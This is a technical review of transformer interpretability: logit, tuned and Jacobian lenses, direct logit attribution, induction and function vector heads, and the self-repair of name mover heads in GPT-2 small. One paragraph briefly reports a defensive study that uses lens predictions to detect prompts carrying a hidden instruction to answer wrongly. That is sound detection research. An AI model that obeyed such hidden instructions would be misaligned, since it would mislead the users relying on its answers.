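The inventors of the Jacobian lens tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts that required an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst. The ranking alone isn't very persuasive, because the inventors chose tests that suit their lens's purpose. Their ablation results are stronger evidence. On prompts that required several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as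 much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's actual next token. A lens can therefore predict the output well but locate the computation behind it poorly, or the reverse. Even the Jacobian lens can't replace ablation, because it averages responses to small changes over many prompts, while removing a head makes a larger change on one prompt.

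### What one head adds to a logit

Direct logit attribution applies the logit lens calculation to a single component. The final stream is a sum, so the logit splits into one term for each component:

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{e\cdot u_t}{\sigma(r)} + \sum_{l,h}\frac{a_{l,h}\cdot u_t}{\sigma(r)} + \sum_{l}\frac{m_l\cdot u_t}{\sigma(r)}$$

The terms add up only if each one uses the scale $\sigma(r)$ of the complete stream, so the calculation keeps that scale fixed. For the logit difference between a correct token $t$ and a wrong token $s$, the head's attribution is:

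$$\text{DLA}_{l,h} = \frac{a_{l,h}\cdot(u_t-u_s)}{\sigma(r)}$$

This is the head's direct effect, with the sign flipped, when the experimenter replaces its output with zeros and holds everything else fixed.

Suppose a model's vectors have only two entries. Let $u_{\text{Mary}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (0, 1)$, so that $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} = (1, -1)$. The final stream is $(7, 1)$, and its scale is the root mean square of its entries, $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. Head B is in a later layer than head A.

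| Component | Output | Output · (1, −1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, −1) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Head B | (−4, 1) | −5 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | (7, 1) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 6 | 1.2 |

Head A seems to supply most of Mary's margin of 1.2, but the effect of removing A depends on how B responds. If B writes $(-4, 1)$ regardless of A, removing A leaves a stream of $(3, 2)$, and the margin falls to 0.2 at the old scale, or to about 0.4 once the model recomputes the scale. If B instead writes the negative of whatever A wrote, then without A it writes nothing, so the stream stays at $(7, 1)$ and the margin at 1.2. The intact run is the same in both cases, so the attributions are too.

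*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads with nearly the same calculation. It does not assume that the scores add up to the effect of an intervention, because the final scale can change and later components can respond, as in this example.

### A head whose output later layers erase

Several heads in gelu-4l, a four-layer language model, behave much like a B that erases A. In 2023, researchers tracked the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, on 300 samples of the model's training text. They measured how much of that output remained in the residual stream at each later point, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. The value was about 1 after L0H2 wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and was close to 0 after the attention heads in layer 2 had run. Six of those heads, L2H2 to L2H7, wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, with a combined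 median of −0.903.

To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the vectors that the layer 2 heads use to compute their own outputs. Everything else in the model still received L0H2's output. Most of the erasing stopped, confirming that it depended on L0H2.

The erasing makes attribution misleading. The researchers picked four prompts because L0H2 had a sizable attribution on them. One was "I went to university at Michigan", after which the model preferred "State" to "University" by 1.89 logits. They then fed L0H2 unrelated text of the same length. Its attribution barely changed on any of the four prompts, so it couldn't have reflected anything about Michigan. When they did the same to the heads with the highest attributions on these prompts, those heads' attributions changed drastically.

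The heads that erase L0H2's output also get misleading attributions, but with the opposite sign. Across roughly 30,000 positions, their combined attribution had a correlation of only −0.159 with L0H2's, perhaps because they also do unrelated work. For the part of their output that they computed from L0H2's output, the correlation was −0.716. Someone who looked only at attributions might conclude that L0H2 promotes a prediction and six later heads suppress it, when much of this apparent opposition is the later heads removing what L0H2 wrote.

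L0H2 may still be necessary, because the heads in layer 1 can read its output before layer 2 erases it, and what they do with it may well affect the prediction. The experiment covers only one head in one small model, so it can't show how common such erasing is. However, McGrath and colleagues found that attribution and ablation disagree widely in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model.

### Heads that attribution cannot find

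A necessary head can also have an attribution of zero, as previous-token heads do. This can happen to a head at the final position too, if it only changes where a later head attends.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) defends attribution for a narrower purpose. The study gave models prompts containing contradictory worked examples and looked for the heads that resolve the conflict at the output. Patching clean activations into a head that detects the conflict removes the conflict, so patching would wrongly flag that head as one that resolves it. Attribution avoids this by measuring what each head contributes to the output given the conflicting evidence it received.

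But in the same study, ablating a separate group of heads significantly lowered the scores of the heads that attribution had selected. The selected heads therefore depended on heads that attribution had left out, so a list of the heads with the largest attributions would not fully explain how the model handles the conflict.

Attribution may also fail for early heads because their outputs aren't yet in the coordinates that the output matrix uses. A model could rotate all its vectors after one layer and compensate in the weights of the next. It would compute the same function, but the logit lens would give nonsense between the two layers. This is unlikely in a transformer, since each layer adds to the existing stream, but how closely early layers match the output's coordinates varies by model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a model describing a ball sport while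 avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the name of the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave only fragments of punctuation, at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens found the right word at every depth, though weakly.

### Information that a lens can find but the model doesn't use

Even when a lens shows the right information, the model may not be using it. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contained a table that paired languages with symbols, a passage in one of the languages, and a request for the matching symbol. Mazaheri copied activations from a run with a passage in another language, then measured how far the other language rose in the Jacobian lens's ranking and whether the model switched to its symbol.

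At layer 39, copying the whole residual stream, the attention layer's output, or a single head's output improved the other language's rank in the logit lens by similar factors, roughly 40 to 70. But copying the stream switched the answer to the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 pairs, while copying the attention output did so in 1 pair and copying the head's output in none. The two smaller replacements shifted the model's preference somewhat, but the stream's effect was 7.4 times that of the weakest replacement. Judging the head by its effect on the lens would therefore have greatly overestimated its influence on the answer.

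Results for single heads also depended on which prompts Mazaheri paired. On a second task, tracking objects as they changed places, between 15 and 23 of 42 components had a significant effect on the lens, depending on the pairing. Only 14 had one under all four pairings, and of the twelve that had one under only some pairings, ten were individual heads.

The opposite error occurs too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used trained linear classifiers, rather than a logit lens, to study image models that count objects. In middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions strongly affected the answer, although the classifiers could barely extract the count from them. In the last layer, the classifiers extracted the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the answer.

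### Uses that hold up

The logit lens is most reliable near the end of the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that all three lenses converged on the model's next-token prediction in the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also consider the logit lens very useful somewhat earlier, where it finds many of the same intermediate concepts as the Jacobian lens. Attribution is also safest for late heads, because few later components could erase their output or respond to it. It therefore works much better for a name mover head close to the output of GPT-2 small than for a head in the first layer.

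Attribution is also a fast way to pick heads for further testing, but a poor way to decide which ones belong in a circuit. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared attribution with patching in transformers that fit formulas to data. The circuits chosen by attribution were consistently larger and contained many unnecessary components. The attribution scores also had no obvious cutoff for deciding which heads to include.

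The choice of lens may matter less for broad trends across layers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used tuned lenses to repeat an analysis of yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant change in the results, but this was an exploratory check with one random seed and 100 prompts.

Some applications of the lens need only a correlation. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of tuned lens predictions in Pythia 12B to detect prompts with a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer. Detection was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks, and it didn't require knowing which heads had caused the unusual sequence. The lens wasn't essential, since a simpler detector that used only the middle layer's activations did about as well on most tasks.

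The experimenter still has to remove the head to judge whether it is necessary. If removing it hurts the prediction less than the head's attribution would suggest, applying the logit lens to the runs with and without the head can indicate the layers where the difference between them shrinks.

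## Do models need their induction heads to learn from context?

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions by using the text in its prompt, without changing its weights. Researchers first credited it to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Later ablations support this for literal copying in several small models, though researchers often had to remove several heads at once to see an effect. Larger models seem to rely mostly on a different kind of head to learn tasks from worked examples.

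### How two heads continue a repetition

Suppose the text so far is "cat moon seven rope cat moon". A model that continues the repetition should predict "seven". To do this at the second "moon", in position 6, it has to find "seven" in position 3. But the vector in position 3 initially encodes only the token "seven" and its position, so it doesn't show that the previous token was "moon".

A previous-token head in an early layer adds that information. At every position, it attends to the token just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. For example, position 3 is marked as following "moon", and position 4 as following "seven".

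At position 6, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token, "moon", with the marks at earlier positions. Only position 3 has a mark for "moon", so the head puts most of its attention there. It then copies the token at that position, "seven", which raises that token's logit.

The comparison is a product of two residual stream vectors and a learned matrix $W_{QK}$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

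Let $e(t)$ be the vector for token $t$, and let $P$ be the matrix through which the previous-token head writes. The stream at position $j$ then contains $P\,e(t_{j-1})$ as well as $e(t_j)$, so the score includes this term:

$$e(t_i)^\top W_{QK}\, P\, e(t_{j-1})$$

In an induction head, this term is large when $t_{j-1}$ and $t_i$ are the same token. In the example, $i = 6$ and $j = 3$, and both tokens are "moon". What the tokens mean doesn't matter, so the two heads can continue a random sequence as well as a familiar phrase. If only one head wrote the marks, removing that head would make the induction head fail.

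### The original evidence

Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in two-layer models without MLP layers. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning more generally. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

In attention-only models with up to three layers, this measure improved when induction heads formed during training, and removing the heads made it worse. This was causal evidence, but such small models have few later layers that could compensate.

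The evidence from larger models was mainly correlational. Heads with the induction attention pattern formed at about the time the measure of in-context learning improved, but anything else that formed then would fit the timing equally well.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied published copies of the Pythia models saved during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples began rising at about the same time but kept rising after the heads' induction scores had leveled off or dipped, so stronger induction can't explain the later gains.

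### Copying random sequences

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight models on a synthetic copying task with repeated random tokens, the purest test of an induction head. In each model, he zeroed the head with the highest induction score and compared the damage with that from zeroing each of 24 random heads. He also removed the MLP in the same layer.

The intact models had copying scores between 11.4 and 17.7. The table shows how much each removal lowered the score, with negative values for improvements. The middle column shows how far the head's effect was from the average effect of a random head, in standard deviations.

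| Model | Cost of removing the top induction head | Distance from random heads | Cost of removing the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.097 | −0.09 | 0.258 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.056 | −1.50 | 0.123 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.109 |
| OPT-125M | 0.466 | 9.57 | 0.144 |
| OPT-350M | 0.039 | 0.48 | 0.096 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.413 | 0.89 | 2.158 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.652 | 4.25 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.094 | 2.07 | −0.270 |

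Removing the top head had a statistically significant effect in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each with a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 random heads for comparison. But it lowered their copying scores by only about 4%, 9% and 1% respectively. No single head was necessary for most of the copying in any of the eight models, and removing the top head had almost no effect in the GPT-2 family.

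Saldaña Ulloa describes the effect of removing the MLP as comparable to that of removing the head or larger, and gives Pythia-70M as an example. That holds for the five models where removing the head had no significant effect. In the other three, removing the MLP did less damage than removing the head, and in Pythia-410M it improved copying.

Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed several heads at once. His prompts consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. He defined the induction gain as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second:

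$$G = \text{loss}_{\text{first block}} - \text{loss}_{\text{second block}}$$

In GPT-2 small, the gain was $12.61 - 0.21 = 12.40$ nats. Replacing the outputs of the five heads with the highest induction scores by their averages eliminated 60.8% of this gain. Removing five random heads from the same layers typically reduced the gain by 0.5%.

These percentages correspond to very large changes in probability. The intact model gave the correct token in the second block a typical probability of about 81%. Without the five heads, that fell to about 1 in 2,100. Removing the heads badly damaged copying, but the model still predicted tokens in the second block far better than in the first, where the typical probability was about 1 in 300,000.

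The two studies suggest that GPT-2 small's other induction heads can compensate when one is removed. If the five heads contributed equally and independently, removing one would reduce the gain by about 12%, but Saldaña Ulloa found no reduction from removing the head with the highest induction score. The comparison is rough because he used zero ablation and different prompts, and because that head may not be the one that contributes most.

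### The wider group around the induction heads

Some copying survives without the five heads, so Wang looked for the other heads involved. He didn't choose them by their behavior. Instead, he calculated from the weights how closely each head's output matches what each later head reads:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert W \rVert}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, $R$ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high value means the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes. Wang linked the pairs with unusually high values, and a clustering algorithm divided the linked heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads.

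| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Induction gain lost | Gain lost with random heads (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| L4H11, a previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
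| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Removing the whole community almost eliminated copying. Removing only the 25 heads outside the top five reduced the gain by 72.9%, even with all five induction heads still running, so some of those 25 must supply the induction heads with information. Others may be weaker induction heads, because the cutoff at five was arbitrary.

That cutoff matters even more in bigger models. Removing the top five heads cost 4.7% of the gain in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, which has 720. In Pythia-2.8B, with 1,024 heads, it cost 41.3%, so the effect doesn't simply shrink with size. Removing the whole community cost at least 86% of the gain in all six models, but the result is more informative in some than in others:

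- In GPT-2 medium, the community has 47 heads. Removing it cost 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for random heads. This is the cleanest replication.
- In GPT-2 large, the community has 184 heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. Damage that severe goes well beyond copying.
- In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 heads, which is too many to count as a specific mechanism. But removing 443 heads from outside it typically cost only 2.9% of the gain, so the boundary does separate heads that matter for copying from heads that don't.
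- In GPT-Neo-125M, removing equally many random heads from outside the community already cost 63.5%, and Wang doesn't count this model as evidence.

MLP layers contribute to copying too. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly their outputs match what the five induction heads read. Removing the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. No small group of neurons was necessary, which may help explain why removing a whole MLP affected copying in some of Saldaña Ulloa's models.

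### Previous-token heads in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads attend more on average to the previous token than to the token at any other distance. Most of these heads also attend substantially to other tokens. L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, while for L4H11 the ratio is about a hundred to one.

The early previous-token heads find the previous token by elimination. Their attention scores are higher for later positions, and a transformer blocks attention to future tokens, so the current token would normally score highest. But these heads also give a low score to any token that matches the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

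L4H11 works differently and seems to combine signals from the earlier heads. One researcher tested this by averaging the position information in groups of ten, which made neighboring tokens hard to tell apart. Doing this just before L2H2 badly disrupted its attention pattern, but just before L4H11 it had little effect. L4H11's pattern did change when the researcher stopped some positions from attending to the previous token in layers 0 to 3.

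Changing L4H11's output can also change what the model copies. On a prompt where GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja", the researcher redirected L4H11's attention so that it would mark "pirate" as the word that had followed "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65%, and that of "turtle" fell to 26%. This shows that later heads use L4H11's marks, but it doesn't test whether the model needs the correct marks, because the researcher supplied a false one at double strength.

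Wang's ablations do test this. Judging by the weights, L4H11 is the head whose output best matches what all five induction heads use to find their target, but removing it reduced the induction gain by only 1.9%. Removing the other 24 heads in its community reduced the gain by 13.5%, and removing them together with L4H11 reduced it by 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate effects. Copying mostly survives if either L4H11 or the other 24 heads remain, as expected if they are redundant.

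The early previous-token heads are natural candidates for the substitutes, but Wang removed the 24 heads together, so the result doesn't identify the substitutes. The 13.5% figure is also hard to interpret, because removing one of the five random sets used for comparison caused a 36.1% drop.

Rushing and Nanda remarked informally that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be self-repaired. That could be consistent with Wang's result if the other heads always write similar marks, not only when L4H11 is missing. Wang measured only the model's final predictions, so his experiment can't show whether they do.

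Redundant heads can still depend on the same information. Wang also removed two of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, choosing directions that carry much more information about position than about tokens. This destroyed 92.3% of the induction gain, while removing two random directions destroyed 0.2%. But the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, so these directions matter for much more than copying.

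On less regular sequences, induction heads depend on still other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which a hidden context determines which token tends to follow which. The experimenters zeroed every head whose output let a classifier identify the context with more than 85% accuracy. This made the models' predictions worse and left the induction heads less able to attend to the right tokens. Zeroing the same number of random heads did much less damage, and almost none in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

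### Learning a task from worked examples

In few-shot learning, a prompt gives several examples of a task and then a new case. A model might see "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" and have to answer "late". An induction head can't supply this answer by copying, because "late" isn't in the prompt. Copying is more useful when the task is to sort items into two classes, because the examples usually contain both possible answers.

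Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on abstract pattern recognition. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of heads at random. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1% of heads at random lowered performance on the two-class tasks by at most 5.8%, while removing the induction heads lowered it substantially more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, put the largest drop in Crosbie and Shutova's study at about 32%.

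These results show that few-shot performance depends on the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed, but not necessarily on induction, because those heads may also do something else. Yin and Steinhardt tested one alternative, function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples share.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the worked examples, which hides the task. They then replaced one head's output $a$ with $\bar a$, its average over correct examples of the task, and measured how far the model's output for the correct answer $y$ rose:

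$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\text{shuffled prompt};\ a \to \bar a)[y] - f(\text{shuffled prompt})[y]$$

The induction score instead measures the share of attention a head gives to the token an induction head should attend to, when the input is a random sequence of 50 tokens repeated once.

In seven of the 12 models studied, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still related. In most models, the top function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector score. Removing the top induction heads can therefore also remove some of the function vector mechanism.

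Yin and Steinhardt removed 1% to 20% of the attention heads in models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters by replacing each head's output with its average. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads hurt it most. To correct for the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads, they repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function vector heads.

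With this correction, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, but the difference between them grew with model size.

Backup induction heads probably don't explain the result in the larger models. The largest ablation removed 20% of heads, or about 205 in Pythia-6.9B, which would have included most backups along with the main induction heads. But the comparison favors function vector heads in one respect, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on the model's answers to few-shot prompts and selected induction heads by where those heads attend on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing prevents a head from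 scoring well just because it helps with one particular task, but it doesn't remove this difference in selection criteria.

A separate test supports the claim that function vector heads encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model while it processed examples with shuffled answers. Most models recovered most of their normal accuracy, but Pythia-2.8B did not. The combined output is therefore largely sufficient for the tasks in most models, and the ablations show that the heads are also necessary for normal accuracy.

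Induction heads might still matter during training. In the Pythia models, many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while no induction head developed from a function vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

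### Does more induction activity make the heads more necessary?

Sabry and Belz trained their own models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained some only on natural text, and others also on short random sequences followed by a copy, a reversed copy, or a mix of the two, keeping the total amount of training equal. The copies increased induction activity in the two smaller sizes, but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance.

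They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and tested the models on 19 simple few-shot tasks. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, with the change from removing the same number of random heads in parentheses.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With copies | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
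| With reversed copies | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random ones in all 12 comparisons. The damage was greatest in the models trained only on natural text, even at the sizes where extra copying practice had made more heads active. Sabry and Belz suggest that the practice produced several heads able to do the same work, making each less necessary. They didn't test this by removing the heads together.

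Two differences between the studies could explain why these results appear to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's. Sabry and Belz tested models with no more than 1 billion parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in that range. Sabry and Belz also did not correct for heads that carry function vectors.

Sabry and Belz's selection of heads is also a problem, because they took at least one from every layer, whether or not the layer contained a real induction head. In the smallest model trained on natural text, only three of the 12 selected heads had a positive induction score. Removing random heads from that model also raised accuracy by 17.0%, so its results are noisy. The comparison at 1 billion parameters is more reliable, because 12 selected heads had positive scores and removing random heads had a smaller effect.

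### Ordinary text

Average loss on ordinary text hardly reflects how much GPT-2 small needs its induction heads for copying. When Wang removed the five strongest heads, the loss on repeated random tokens rose by 7.44 nats. The loss on text from the Pile, a large and varied collection, rose by only 0.09 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 9%. Most tokens in ordinary text don't continue an exact repetition, and when one does, grammar and familiar phrases often help the model predict it anyway.

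Olsson and colleagues' measure, how much prediction improves between the 50th and 500th tokens, isolates the benefit of context better than average loss does. Yin and Steinhardt calculated it on 10,000 texts from the Pile, again correcting for the overlap between the two kinds of heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of context more than removing function vector heads did, the reverse of what they found for few-shot accuracy. The difference was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no clearly larger effect than removing random heads.

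Olsson and colleagues were therefore right that induction heads help models use a long context, but their measure is a poor guide to few-shot learning. A larger model that loses many of its induction heads loses some of the benefit of a long context, but it can still learn a new task from ten examples about as well as if it had lost the same number of random heads.

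## Why does GPT-2 small still pick the right name after its name mover heads are removed?

The Mary and John task is the best-documented case of heads that can replace one another. GPT-2 small has three name mover heads that raise the logit of the correct name, but removing all three only slightly reduces the model's preference for that name. Later heads make up for most of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the name suppress it less, and other name-copying heads copy it more.

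### The task and the circuit

The task is indirect object identification. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

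The correct name's average probability was only 49%, since many other words can follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the model on this task, perhaps because it defines success more strictly.

The task takes three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The circuit does this with 26 heads in seven classes:

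| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | From "went" to the first "John" | A mark on "went" that it follows "John" |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | From the second "John" to "went" | A second signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
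| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | From the last word to the second "John" | A signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | From the last word to "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | From the last word to "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | From the last word to one or both names | Mostly a higher logit for "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

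The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject. These heads pass on two pieces of information: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit differences were close to a simple sum:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. A signal about an unrelated name gives $s_{\text{name}} = 0$. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers attended to "John" and copied it. So they copy the name that the earlier heads leave available, rather than working out which name is correct.

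### A large contribution and a small loss

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by looking for heads with large direct effects on the logit difference. To check whether they had missed any, they removed all three at once by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal with zero ablation and a single sentence template. The logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The two studies used different prompts and ablation methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger loss here. The loss is still far smaller than the name movers' combined direct effect in the intact model, which was 2.52. If no other component had responded, removing them would have left almost no preference for the correct name.

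The backup heads also seem unimportant when removed on their own:

| Heads removed | Separate losses, summed | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together has 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each one alone. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint effect is close to the sum. Each group can therefore make up for much of the other's absence, as heads A and B did in the toy model. But even with all eleven heads removed, the correct name still leads by 1.27 logits, and Gong and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.4%. Other parts of the model must therefore also favor the correct name.

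No single backup head takes over the whole job. Wang and colleagues removed heads one after another from the circuit, with every other head in the model already mean-ablated. The logit difference started at 2.62 and fell to 2.11 after all three name movers were gone, although removing the third one, L9H6, raised it by 0.20. Removing six backup heads then lowered it to 0.81, in steps of between 0.12 and 0.42. (The starting value is lower than the 3.10 that the paper's main text implies for the same circuit, so the size of the steps is more informative than the level.)

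The heads that determine which name to copy are much harder to replace than the heads that copy it. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 1.31, and removing the induction heads lowered it by 1.34. Each drop is about as large as the one from removing all eleven name-copying heads. If a group of heads is necessary when removing it makes the prediction clearly worse, the S-inhibition heads and the induction heads are each necessary for the task as a group, while the name movers barely qualify.

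### Less suppression of the correct name

The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, both heads did less harm to the correct answer, and L10H7 began to help it. The researchers could not explain the change.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced it to something L10H7 does on all kinds of text, which the paper calls copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word that has just appeared. L10H7 then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

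If earlier layers predict token $t$, the residual stream at the current position contains a large component along the output vector $u_t$. L10H7 can find $t$ in the text because its attention matrices match that component with the position where $t$ occurs. McDougall and colleagues checked this from the weights and found that, for 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a stream made up only of $u_t$ matched $t$ better than any other token. They also calculated what the head writes when it attends to a token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

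To measure how much of L10H7's effect comes from suppressing strongly predicted tokens, the researchers deleted everything else the head wrote on ordinary web text. The remaining output accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. But the same filter preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so the figure distinguishes L10H7 less than it seems to.

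In the Mary and John task, copy suppression produces repair without any substitute:

1. In the intact model, the name movers add a prediction of "Mary" to the residual stream.
2. The negative heads respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit, which cancels part of what the name movers added.
3. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads attend to it less and lower its logit less.

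McDougall and colleagues tested the link between the name movers and the negative heads by changing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers. They replaced it with input from sentences containing three different names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John", with a gap in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

To divide up the repair, they compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal, $x_c$, with its contribution afterward, $y_c$:

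$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The sum includes every component after the name movers. A head that lowers the logit difference by 1.5 in the intact model and by 0.5 after the removal counts as adding 1 to the sum, even though it still lowers the logit difference. By this measure, the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

Part of the name movers' attribution of 2.52 therefore never contributed to the final prediction, because the negative heads were canceling it.

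McDougall and colleagues admit that the account is incomplete. They split the name movers' output into a part along the output vector for "Mary" and a remainder, and found that the remainder did slightly more to direct L10H7's attention toward "Mary". They don't know what information the remainder carries. Weaker suppression alone also can't explain why L10H7 began to help the correct answer in the original experiment, since a head that only stops suppressing "Mary" contributes nothing. L10H7 might have suppressed "John" instead, but neither study tested this.

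It is also unclear why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions. Wang and colleagues suggested that suppression limits the loss from confident mistakes. In support of this, McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They caution that the head's influence on confidence may be a side effect rather than the reason it formed.

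### More copying by the backup heads

Backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| While the name movers predict "Mary" | Attend to "Mary" more | Attend to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lower its logit | Raise its logit |
| After the name movers are gone | Attend less and suppress less | Attend more and copy more |

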